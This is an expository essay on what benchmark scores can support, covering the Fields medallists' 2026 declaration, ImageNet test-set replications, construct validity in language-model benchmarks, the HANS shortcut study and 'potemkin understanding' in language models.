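Mathematicians had a similar dispute in September 2026, when 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration about AI. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the subject's biggest open problems (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). The medallists accept that AI systems can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but in the text that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they object to companies treating such problems "as a benchmark".

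The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights and methods. Other mathematicians then studied the solution, gave talks about it and simplified it, until ideally the ideas could go into a textbook. The solution was "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. AI systems can now produce solutions directly, and companies often rush to announce them before anyone has isolated the new ideas or properly credited earlier work. The medallists fear that a flood of statements marked true or false could "destroy fertile ground".

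The medallists argue that solving a problem no longer guarantees that mathematicians understand more than they did, though this casts no doubt on the proofs. The change is new in mathematics because, until recently, every solver was a person who had to understand the argument. A record score on a machine learning benchmark has never guaranteed better understanding, since a team could reach it by combining tricks.

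Not everyone agreed that understanding should rank first. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who seek understanding to solve problems to those who solve problems to gain understanding. He thinks having both has been good. He grants that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but discovered a rule about successive differences of powers that later made part of his mathematics course much easier.

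Gowers also leads a Cambridge group that tried to get computers to prove interesting theorems by working out how people do it. Language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights, which removes one of the main reasons for the work. He still thinks it is worth understanding how people prove theorems.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) printed further replies. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind noted that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and saw no reason they couldn't build on machine-written proofs in the same way. His point is a good reason to value such proofs, but it doesn't make them explanations. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agreed with the medallists about understanding but thought they had criticized their own institutions too little. Departments count papers and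 journals compete for results, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing what the profession rewards.

### Where the deletion criterion works and where it misfires

The declaration exposes a gap in the deletion criterion, the Alignment Journal's rule that a claim should keep its significance without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The criterion tests whether a claim is general but not whether it explains anything, so a theorem can pass even if a machine proved it and nobody can follow the argument. The journal's editors address explanation separately by requiring that work also advance "conceptual scaffolding or explanatory understanding of AI".

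An explanation can also lack generality. The half-pixel shift that Yadav and Bottou found in MNIST's digits helps explain scores on the official test, but it matters little to anyone who does not use MNIST, so on its own it would fail the deletion criterion.

The criterion works best on a plain set of new questions. Suppose a team writes 1,000 chemistry questions, tries them on twelve models and reports that the best one gets 71% right. Without the questions, a reader has nothing left to learn from the paper. It may well help a company choose a model, but that is a different kind of value from insight. The team could do more with the same sort of material. GSM1k, for instance, is a set of new school mathematics problems written to match an older benchmark and test whether models had already seen the old ones, which bears on how far anyone can trust a published score.

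The word "particular" in the criterion matters when a dataset is built to test one hypothesis. Another researcher could replace Hooker's generated problems with fresh ones made to the same plan, and a conclusion about density should still hold. The claim needs some dataset as evidence but no particular one, so it should pass. But if a paper presents the data as its contribution and mentions the hypothesis only as motivation, an editor may take it for a dataset paper and decline it without noticing the general claim. Rewriting the introduction could probably fix that.

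A theorem whose assumptions fit no real system is at the other extreme. When Breiman returned to academia in 1980 and began reading the *Annals of Statistics*, he found that every article started with an assumed model of how the data were generated, followed by mathematics about that model. If no real data arises that way, the theorem is still true, but we learn nothing about the world from it. Strictly, such a theorem also fails the criterion, because it has no significance to keep. In practice, editors will probably let more empty theorems through than empty benchmarks, because anyone can see whether a claim depends on a dataset, while judging whether an assumption is realistic takes expertise.

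Assumptions don't have to be perfectly realistic for a theorem to be useful. One of Vapnik's results concerns classifiers that separate two classes of training examples with the widest possible margin. It assumes that all the examples are independent draws from the same source. On average over training sets of size N, the error on new examples is then at most

(expected number of support vectors) / (N − 1),

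where the support vectors are the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. If a classifier trained on 10,001 examples has 300 support vectors on average, its expected error is at most 3%. A test score could also show that the error is low, but the theorem connects the error to something a researcher can count and try to reduce, and it applies to any data that meets the assumption. Breiman had a low opinion of most statistical theory, yet he credited Vapnik's with a major advance. He wanted something similar for boosting, an effective way of combining predictors that nobody could fully explain, and he headed a section of one paper "My kingdom for some good theory."

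### The Fragile Families Challenge

Freiesleben and Zezulka use a 2017 benchmark that led to a claim about people as a case study of what scores can support. Sociologists had interviewed more than 4,200 families six times over 15 years. The families were drawn from a survey of births to unmarried parents in large US cities. The sociologists invited other researchers to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades, "grit" (a measure of perseverance), and whether the household had suffered material hardship in the past year. The data contained 12,942 variables. The sociologists scored the predictions on answers from the latest interviews, which they had not yet made public, so no entrant could have trained on them.

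The metric compared each model's squared errors with those from guessing the training-set average for every family:

score = 1 − (model's squared error) / (squared error of guessing the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. None of the 160 submitted models came close to 1. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for being laid off. The best predictions of hardship removed less than a quarter of the squared error. Simple models with a few variables were often about as good as complex ones.

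Researchers learned very little from who won the challenge. When the organisers resampled the test data, the winning model for grades changed more than half the time, so winning depended a lot on chance. Researchers learned more from the fact that everyone did badly, using many different methods. This led some of them to ask whether life outcomes are unpredictable in principle.

The scores cannot show that the outcomes are unpredictable, although that claim would be general enough to meet the deletion criterion because it does not depend on any model or dataset. Even after 160 inaccurate models, a better model or better data might still make accurate predictions possible, and one accurate model would be enough to prove that an outcome is predictable. The data had only about one family for every three variables, which makes it hard for any method to learn reliable patterns.

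Other researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. Some of the survey's measurements were too coarse or wrongly recorded. The survey also missed some relevant facts, such as one girl's strong support from people outside her immediate family, which helped explain why her grades were better than predicted. Other important events happened after the survey. In a separate study of people in their forties, a model of hourly wages scored 0.53 on the same metric, so at least some life outcomes are much more predictable than the six in the challenge.

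Freiesleben and Zezulka settle on the narrower claim that, with the data usually available, predictions of individual life outcomes are very likely to be poor overall, especially for young and marginalised people. This claim should also meet the deletion criterion, because studies of reoffending, mortality and long-term unemployment have found much the same. It is a prediction about future attempts, and the interviews only partly explain it.

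An editor applying the criterion to the Fragile Families Challenge would reject a paper that only announced the task and the scores, but could accept one that used the same scores to argue for a limit on prediction. The criterion therefore applies to the paper and not to its later use, which is reasonable, since an editor can't know what other people will do with a dataset. But the general claims drawn from a benchmark often come years later and from someone else. The 2009 ImageNet paper would fail the criterion. Ten years later, another team rebuilt the test set and found that models kept their ranking on the new images. An editor could accept that second paper, even though the team could not have done the work without the first.

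## What a benchmark score can support

A score describes how one model did on one test set. LeNet-5's error rate on MNIST supports a conclusion about other digits only if the test images resemble them in the right way. Freiesleben and Zezulka, whose article *Philosophy of Science* accepted in August 2026, take their account of such conclusions from educational testing, where examiners have long had to justify judging a pupil by the marks on one paper. They write it as

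M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for some assumptions, and I for the inference a researcher wants to draw. The scores imply the conclusion only together with the assumptions.

On this account, validity is a property of the conclusion drawn from a benchmark score, not of the benchmark itself. An MNIST score may be good evidence of how well a model recognizes digits from similar writers but poor evidence of how well it recognizes handwriting in general. A researcher should state the intended conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against each, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Michael Kane, whose work on educational tests this account adapts, compared the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge. Since one failed span makes the bridge unusable, it makes sense to check the weakest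 step first.

### Empirical error and expected error

The most modest conclusion is that a model will do about as well on new examples of the same kind. The empirical error of a model f is its average error on the test set:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of test examples, xᵢ is one example, yᵢ is its recorded answer, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, and ℓ is the penalty that the metric assigns. For ordinary accuracy the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so LeNet-5's empirical error is 95/10,000, or 0.95%. The expected error is

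R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

the average penalty over all the examples (X, Y) that the source of the data could produce. Nobody can observe it directly, because that would take an unlimited supply of examples. The empirical error is an estimate of it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that make the estimate sound:

- The test data are independent of the model, so nobody has used them to train it.
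- The test examples are independent draws from a single source.
- There are enough of them.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, some reuse of a test set does not always invalidate the estimate, though it can make the margin of error much wider.

If the test data are independent of the model and come from independent draws, the effect of the test's size is easy to calculate. For a model with accuracy p on n items, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the expected accuracy, is about

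√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model scores 80.9% on a benchmark of 500 items, the standard error is √(0.809 × 0.191/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the score is compatible with an expected accuracy of roughly 77% to 84%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, because the number of items is under the square root.

This margin accounts only for chance in which items were sampled. If several of the 500 items are about the same passage, the items are not independent and the true margin is wider. If the items are easier than the questions users will ask, the score will overstate how well the model answers those questions, however many items there are.

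### From one benchmark to the task in general

Researchers usually want to claim more than that a model will score about the same on similar data. Freiesleben and Zezulka break these larger claims into steps and give sufficient conditions for each. A claim needs the conditions for every step it relies on to hold, so broader claims need more evidence.

| Step | Conclusion | Conditions it adds |
|---|---|---|
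| Generalization | The model has the same error on new data of the same kind | Test data independent of the model; independent draws from one source; enough examples |
| Extrapolation | It has the same error on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up on related tasks and data; the score is informative about other metrics |
| Conceptualization | It has the same error on the task in general | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task; the data represent its classes; the metric reflects success |
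| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair across groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

Extrapolation depends mostly on experiments, and conceptualization on arguments about what the task is. Some researchers concluded from the Fragile Families Challenge that life outcomes are unpredictable. That conclusion also requires an inference from the errors of the submitted models to the lowest error any model could achieve.

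Each step before the decision can also concern a model's rank instead of its error. The difference mattered a great deal for ImageNet, where the best reported error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015 and researchers wanted to infer progress in image classification from that drop.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

By 2019 researchers had been tuning models against the same ImageNet images for almost ten years, so the models were no longer independent of the test data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set to check how much this mattered. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals, gave Mechanical Turk workers the original labelling instructions, and selected 10,000 images, ten for each of the 1,000 classes. Then they ran existing models on the new images.

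Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. These are some of the results, with ranks among all the ImageNet models tested:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
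| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance cannot explain the drop, since the 95% margin for 10,000 images is at most one point either way. The pattern also doesn't fit the most obvious explanation, overfitting to the old test images. If researchers had mostly been fitting models to those images, the most recent models should have lost the most. But across all the models, new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old images came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this test would miss a form of overfitting that affected every model about equally.

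They suspected that the new images were slightly harder. For each image, they had recorded a selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. They made three test sets from the same pool of photographs, all with labels they had checked. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when the mean selection frequency was 0.73, 3.2 points lower when it was 0.85, and 2.1 points higher when it was 0.93. This spread of about 14 points is as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks they tested, leaving out AlexNet and a few networks of similar accuracy. Choosing which correctly labelled photographs to keep can therefore change a score as much as years of work on models.

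Recht and colleagues chose the test set with a frequency of 0.73 as their main one because the original images had scored 0.71 and they wanted a close match. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the match was worse than it looked. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the frequencies were noisy. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of two-headed ones. If you flip every coin ten times, a few fair coins will come up heads each time and look two-headed. Similarly, Flickr photographs were on average less recognisable than ImageNet's, so when one seemed to match an ImageNet image, its measured frequency was often too high by chance.

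Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2%, compared with 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5 points. Overfitting could account for some of those 3.6 points, as could other differences between the two sets of images. Most of the drop came from how the new images were chosen, though people still quote the full figure as evidence that models fail on fresh data.

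### Other image datasets

Recht and colleagues tried to copy ImageNet, so their results are weak evidence about less similar images. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, had already tested 16 networks on 12 other datasets, including photographs of food, birds, cars and textures. They measured the correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the other datasets. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship.

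The correlation depended on how they used the networks. When they kept what a network had learned from ImageNet and trained only a simple classifier on top, it was 0.99. When they continued training the whole network on the new data, it was 0.96. When they trained the same designs from scratch, it fell to 0.55. With training from scratch, the correlation was 0.86 for the larger datasets but 0.29 for the seven with fewer than 10,000 training images, too weak to distinguish from chance.

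The correlation of 0.99 also depended on training all 16 networks on ImageNet with the same settings. When Kornblith and colleagues used versions that other people had trained and published, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. Some of those people had used training tricks that changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point but made the networks' learned features much less useful on other datasets. This effect was about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. The tricks mattered less when the whole network was trained further on the new dataset.

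This study is better evidence about network designs than about the particular models on a leaderboard. A leaderboard usually ranks finished models whose makers chose their own settings, which is closer to the case where the correlation disappeared. Freiesleben and Zezulka are therefore too generous when they summarise the study as showing that rankings are preserved almost perfectly.

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could and trained nine well-known designs on it from scratch, ranging from AlexNet to a vision transformer. The dataset matches ImageNet's size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but shares none of its classes. Software picked the images from the web by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. Salaudeen and Hardt knew which ranking of the designs would make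 the better story, so they fixed the amount of tuning for each design in advance.

All nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Their accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot and from 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but on both datasets the best design was right about one and a half times as often as AlexNet. If researchers had spent the 2010s competing on ImageNot, they would probably have recognised the same designs as improvements. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a benchmark may not need clean labels to rank designs well.

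The sample is small, and Salaudeen and Hardt chose its nine designs for their influence, judged partly by whether the main software libraries offered them. A design that worked only on ImageNet would have been less likely to become popular, so the selection may make rankings look more stable than they are. Some of the leading designs are so close in accuracy that retraining them could change their order. Salaudeen and Hardt limit their conclusion to the use of benchmarks for tracking progress in design, and warn against extending it to their use for measuring what a model can do.

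*Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) gives evidence against stable rankings. It tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected for practical problems, such as classifying images from camera traps or satellites. On several datasets, models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not consistently better. For some tasks, adding altered copies of the training images improved accuracy when a better model design did not. Freiesleben and Zezulka do not discuss this study, but it narrows their conclusion about rankings. A high ImageNet ranking is a fairly good guide to performance on other collections of web photographs, but is less reliable for practical tasks.

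### Whether ImageNet represents image classification

Even perfect agreement between benchmarks would not show that they test the right thing, since they could all share a fault. A researcher who uses ImageNet results to draw conclusions about image classification in general has to defend the choice of classes, images and metric.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes came from WordNet, a large dictionary-like database of English. The dataset's makers picked most of the classes at random, then added 90 dog breeds to make the test harder. A model's score therefore depends partly on how well it can tell similar dogs apart. This ability is reasonable to test, but giving it so much weight is odd.

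ImageNet's images are less varied than they could be because workers had to agree on what each one showed. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt studied a version of ImageNet whose images were selected using only their captions. Models trained on the original ImageNet did much worse on this version. They argue that selecting photographs by looking at them favours stereotypical examples, such as a throne alone in the middle of the picture.

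Each image also has only one official label, although about a fifth have several plausible ones. The ImageNet competition dealt with this by letting a model make five guesses and counting the answer as right if the official label was among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka show that this top-5 metric can give strange results. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan are counted as right, while standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier are counted as wrong, even if the picture shows a schnauzer beside a mailbox on a street. A metric that accepts every correct label would avoid this.

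Better labels leave the order of models mostly intact but shrink some of the gaps between them. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels from human annotators and found that some of the apparent progress on the original labels came from models learning the quirks of the labelling process. By then, the annotators on average preferred the models' answers to the official labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reported that more accurate models also made more human-like mistakes, which suggests that the gains were partly real. But its annotators could not, on average, tell the best models' answers from ImageNet's own labels, so such simple checks could no longer show whether further gains were meaningful.

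### Why rankings hold up better than scores

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet error rates do not carry over to image classification in general, or even to similar benchmarks. A model that gets 83% of images right on one test set can have an accuracy more than ten points different on the next. They think there is much better support for claiming that one model classifies images better than another, and that this is enough to track engineering progress. Given the evidence from Kornblith and from Fang, that claim should be limited to models with similar training and to new images that are not too specialised.

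Recht and colleagues offer a simple model as one possible explanation for how scores can change while rankings stay the same. In the model, every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the skill minus the difficulty. Harder images then lower every score, but the classifier with more skill still scores higher. This explanation would fail if one classifier were better at dogs and another at satellite images, because the mix of images would then determine which scored higher.

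According to the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the stability of rankings does not extend to benchmarks that combine many different tasks, such as those used to test language models. Combining results from several tasks has problems similar to those of combining votes. Suppose a benchmark orders models by their average rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and B beats A on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 against 1.67. Someone then adds two weaker models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth place on that task and its average rank becomes 2, so B takes the lead even though neither model's answers have changed.

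Language models also train on different text, and some have seen more material that resembles the test. The essay compares this to ranking students who have prepared unequally for an exam. One remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, which makes the comparison closer to the one in ImageNot.

### Construct validity in language-model benchmarks

Many language-model benchmarks try to measure a property, or construct, that is harder to define than image classification, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe a trait like extraversion directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that to measure such properties, researchers also need a theory of what the construct is and how it relates to others, and test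 items that represent the behaviour the theory predicts. A test can mismeasure a construct by leaving out part of it or by depending on something else, as when a mathematics test is hard because of its wording rather than its mathematics.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how benchmark papers handle this. It started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out clearly irrelevant papers, leaving 522. Then 29 experts read those papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A reviewer answered questions about each paper's construct, task, metric and claims.

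The main counts were:

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what it was measuring | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared its benchmark with others on a similar construct | 35.2% |
| Included a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

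Almost half of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the papers had a definition that most researchers would accept. Fewer than 10% used a complete real-world task, and about one in eight took all of their items from easily available data. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will do with awkward numbers.

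The low figure for statistics is the most surprising, because the standard error takes one line to calculate and concerns the most modest claim a benchmark can support. Most of these papers made claims about reasoning or safety without showing how much their scores could have varied by chance.

Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems that many developers have used to test reasoning. Its makers wrote the problems from scratch, had people check them, and reported how much results varied between runs. They said that the problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but did not measure the two separately. Bean and colleagues judge the benchmark generally valid for primary-school mathematics, but there is much less support for treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

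The review has limits. Two reviewers coded the same 46 papers with moderate agreement (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The search left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The finding that nearly every paper had a weakness is less serious than it sounds, since few papers of any kind would pass every item on a long checklist. The 53.4% probably overstates how many papers had good evidence of validity, because it counts papers that offered any evidence, good or bad.

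Their advice, which largely follows from the counts, is that authors should define what they want to measure, separately test any other skills the task requires, sample items deliberately, report uncertainty, and study the errors that models make. For example, if models fail a reasoning test mainly because they format their answers wrongly, the test needs fixing. Some of these steps also appear in the 2026 NeurIPS rules.

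### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Researchers can check what a test measures by comparing its scores with other measures. A new test of patience that ranked people exactly as an intelligence test did would probably not be measuring patience. *Safetywashing* (2024) applied this check to AI safety benchmarks, measuring how closely the safety scores of dozens of chat models followed the models' general capabilities and training compute. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities.

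A developer could therefore improve its safety scores just by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. The paper's title refers to this practice. But a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since a test that gave random scores would also have a low correlation.

A safety score that correlates highly with general capability can still support some conclusions. Suppose a benchmark counts how often a model gives false medical information, and more capable models do so less often. The score may be a valid measure of false medical information, and patients are better off when it improves. But it can't show that safety research caused the improvement, or that developers need to do anything about safety beyond making models more capable. The correlations were measured on chat models available in 2024 and could be different for later models or newer tests.

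These distinctions matter more now that governments use benchmarks. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues review about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks. They point out that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several provisions, including the one for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A regulator who classifies a model by its score is making what Freiesleben and Zezulka call a decision inference. Even if the score validly measures capability, the regulator still has to show that the threshold is sensible and that developers won't respond to it in ways that make things worse.

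## When a high score does not show that a model understands

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published the model's scores on exams written for people, such as the SAT and the LSAT, alongside the distribution of human scores. Meta and Anthropic later did much the same for their own models. A high score on these exams may not show that a model understands the material, although readers can easily interpret it that way, as they would a student's score.

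"Understanding" here means a model's grasp of its task, not researchers' grasp of the model. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. People who pass this test have the ability.
2. The model passes this test.
3. Therefore the model has the ability.

The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise is only about people. It would have to cover anything that passes the test, and that broader premise is false. A person who could multiply eight-digit numbers all day without a mistake would surely know what multiplication is, but nobody concludes that a pocket calculator does.

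### Why a test made for people may not transfer

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare giving a language model an intelligence or personality test to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may well display a number, but the arm has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean it was dead. They think the model's test score could be just as meaningless.

Their reason lies in how psychologists build these tests. For a personality test, they choose some traits, write questions that should reflect each one, and try the questions on a sample of the people they want to measure, such as English-speaking adults. They keep the questions whose answers vary together as the theory predicts. A simple version of the underlying model is

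Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ.

Here Xᵢ is the answer to question i, ξ is the person's true level of a trait such as extraversion, αᵢ is a baseline, and εᵢ is noise. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. If a question's loading is high among people but zero among language models, a model's answer carries no information about its extraversion, even if it has some.

A comparison between two groups therefore needs measurement invariance, which means that people or models with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Researchers can look for violations by estimating the loadings separately from people's answers and from models' answers. Similar average scores are much weaker evidence of invariance. On one standard personality test, human averages fall between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. The test includes reversed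 questions, so agreeing that you are talkative raises your extraversion score and agreeing that you are quiet lowers it. A model that answers 4 to both is scored 4 and 2, which average to 3, within the human range. Sühr and a different group of colleagues had found that chat models tend to agree with everything in this way.

Exams are a harder case for this argument, because their questions have right answers. A model that solves an algebra problem has solved it, whatever the loadings are. But we may not be able to infer from a model's score, as we do from a person's, how well it will handle what the exam leaves out. Language models have passed the bar exam, yet Sühr and colleagues also mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. An exam only has to catch the mistakes its candidates are likely to make, and hardly any law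 graduate would invent a case by accident, so bar examiners have little reason to test for it.

### Shortcuts and the HANS experiment

A shortcut is a pattern in the data that lets a model answer correctly without having the ability the benchmark is meant to test. One image classifier labelled a monkey holding a guitar as a person, because guitars usually appeared with people in its training photographs. The same shortcut would have raised its score on ordinary photographs.

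In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for shortcuts in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). The standard benchmark was MNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs. BERT, a leading language model at the time, classified 84% of the test pairs correctly.

Take the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The premise implies the hypothesis, but a model could get this right just by noticing that the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. The same habit would make it accept "The actor paid the judge" after "The actor was paid by the judge", which is wrong. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models relied on three such shortcuts:

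| Shortcut | Accept the hypothesis if... | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | all its words are in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | it is an unbroken run of words in the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

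A model could score well on MNLI even if it relied on the lexical overlap rule, which assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of its words. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 pairs fit this rule and only 261 contradict it, so the rule is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. The exceptions make up less than 0.1% of the training set. If they are equally rare in the test set, a model could get every one of them wrong and lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

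McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test set, HANS, in which half the examples are exceptions. They wrote ten sentence templates for each shortcut, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates. They chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, because a model could reject an absurd sentence like "The book read the student" without using the grammar. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant construction. HANS is the kind of planned problem set that Hooker had wanted, and it tests ap​recise prediction, that a model relying on the shortcuts would get nearly everything right in one half and nearly everything wrong in the other.

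BERT came close to doing exactly that. Guessing would score 50% in every cell of this table:

| Shortcut | BERT's accuracy where the shortcut is right | BERT's accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | nearly 100% | 4% |
| Constituent | nearly 100% | 16% |

Three older models mostly did worse on the misleading pairs. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", BERT scored 0%.

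The sentences might just have been too hard, so McCoy and colleagues also tested people. Three linguists averaged 97%, and 95 Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76%, well below the 92% that another study found for such workers on MNLI. HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. But the workers were about equally accurate whether the right answer was yes (75%) or no (77%), so they were not making BERT's mistake.

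McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates. After retraining, most of the models did very well on HANS, but BERT's MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. A model that confused who had called whom therefore scored almost the same on MNLI as one that did not.

The retrained BERT might have memorised the templates rather than learned grammar. To check, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the extra training and tested BERT on those. It now scored 100% on the subject–object swaps left out of training. But on pairs such as "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" and "The banker ran", where the first sentence does imply the second, its accuracy fell from 100% to 3%. In that case, BERT seems to have replaced one crude rule with another.

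All four models are from 2019 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The lesson about test sets still applies: if the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, a shortcut that works on one will usually work on the other, and the score will not reveal it. That claim doesn't depend on BERT or MNLI, so it should meet the Alignment Journal's deletion criterion, even though McCoy and colleagues list the dataset first among their contributions. But BERT's MNLI score had suggested that it understood these sentences, and another dataset was needed to show that it did not.

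### Potemkin understanding

BERT had been trained for the one task on which it failed, whereas later language models answer questions on almost any subject and can fail in stranger ways. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme when asked to complete an ABAB poem, and then recognised that they did not rhyme.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this kind of failure after the sham villages of Russian legend. They begin by explaining why short exams work for people. People could in principle misunderstand haikus in countless ways, but in practice they do so in only a few. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

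To make this precise, let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as definitions of a haiku and poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation f marks each piece as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone set S is a smallest set of examples for which

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

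A person who gets every example in the keystone set right must therefore understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it also gets them all right but its interpretation f differs from the correct one, f\*. This can happen because the keystone set rules out only the incorrect interpretations in F_h, the set of interpretations people can have, and a model's interpretation may lie outside F_h. An exam that works for people is sure to work for models if models and people can misunderstand a concept in the same ways.

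As a first test of understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to say whether an example was a true instance, produce an instance that met certain constraints, or edit an example so that it became or stopped being an instance. The examples to classify came from sources including recent poetry competitions, economics PhD students and Reddit posts that behavioural scientists had labelled.

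| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong | Lowest and highest share among the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 27.5% | 23.5% to 33% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 23% to 62% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 29% to 52% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate in the first row so that 1 stands for guessing, which gets half of the yes-or-no questions wrong. The models therefore misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, not 55% of them.

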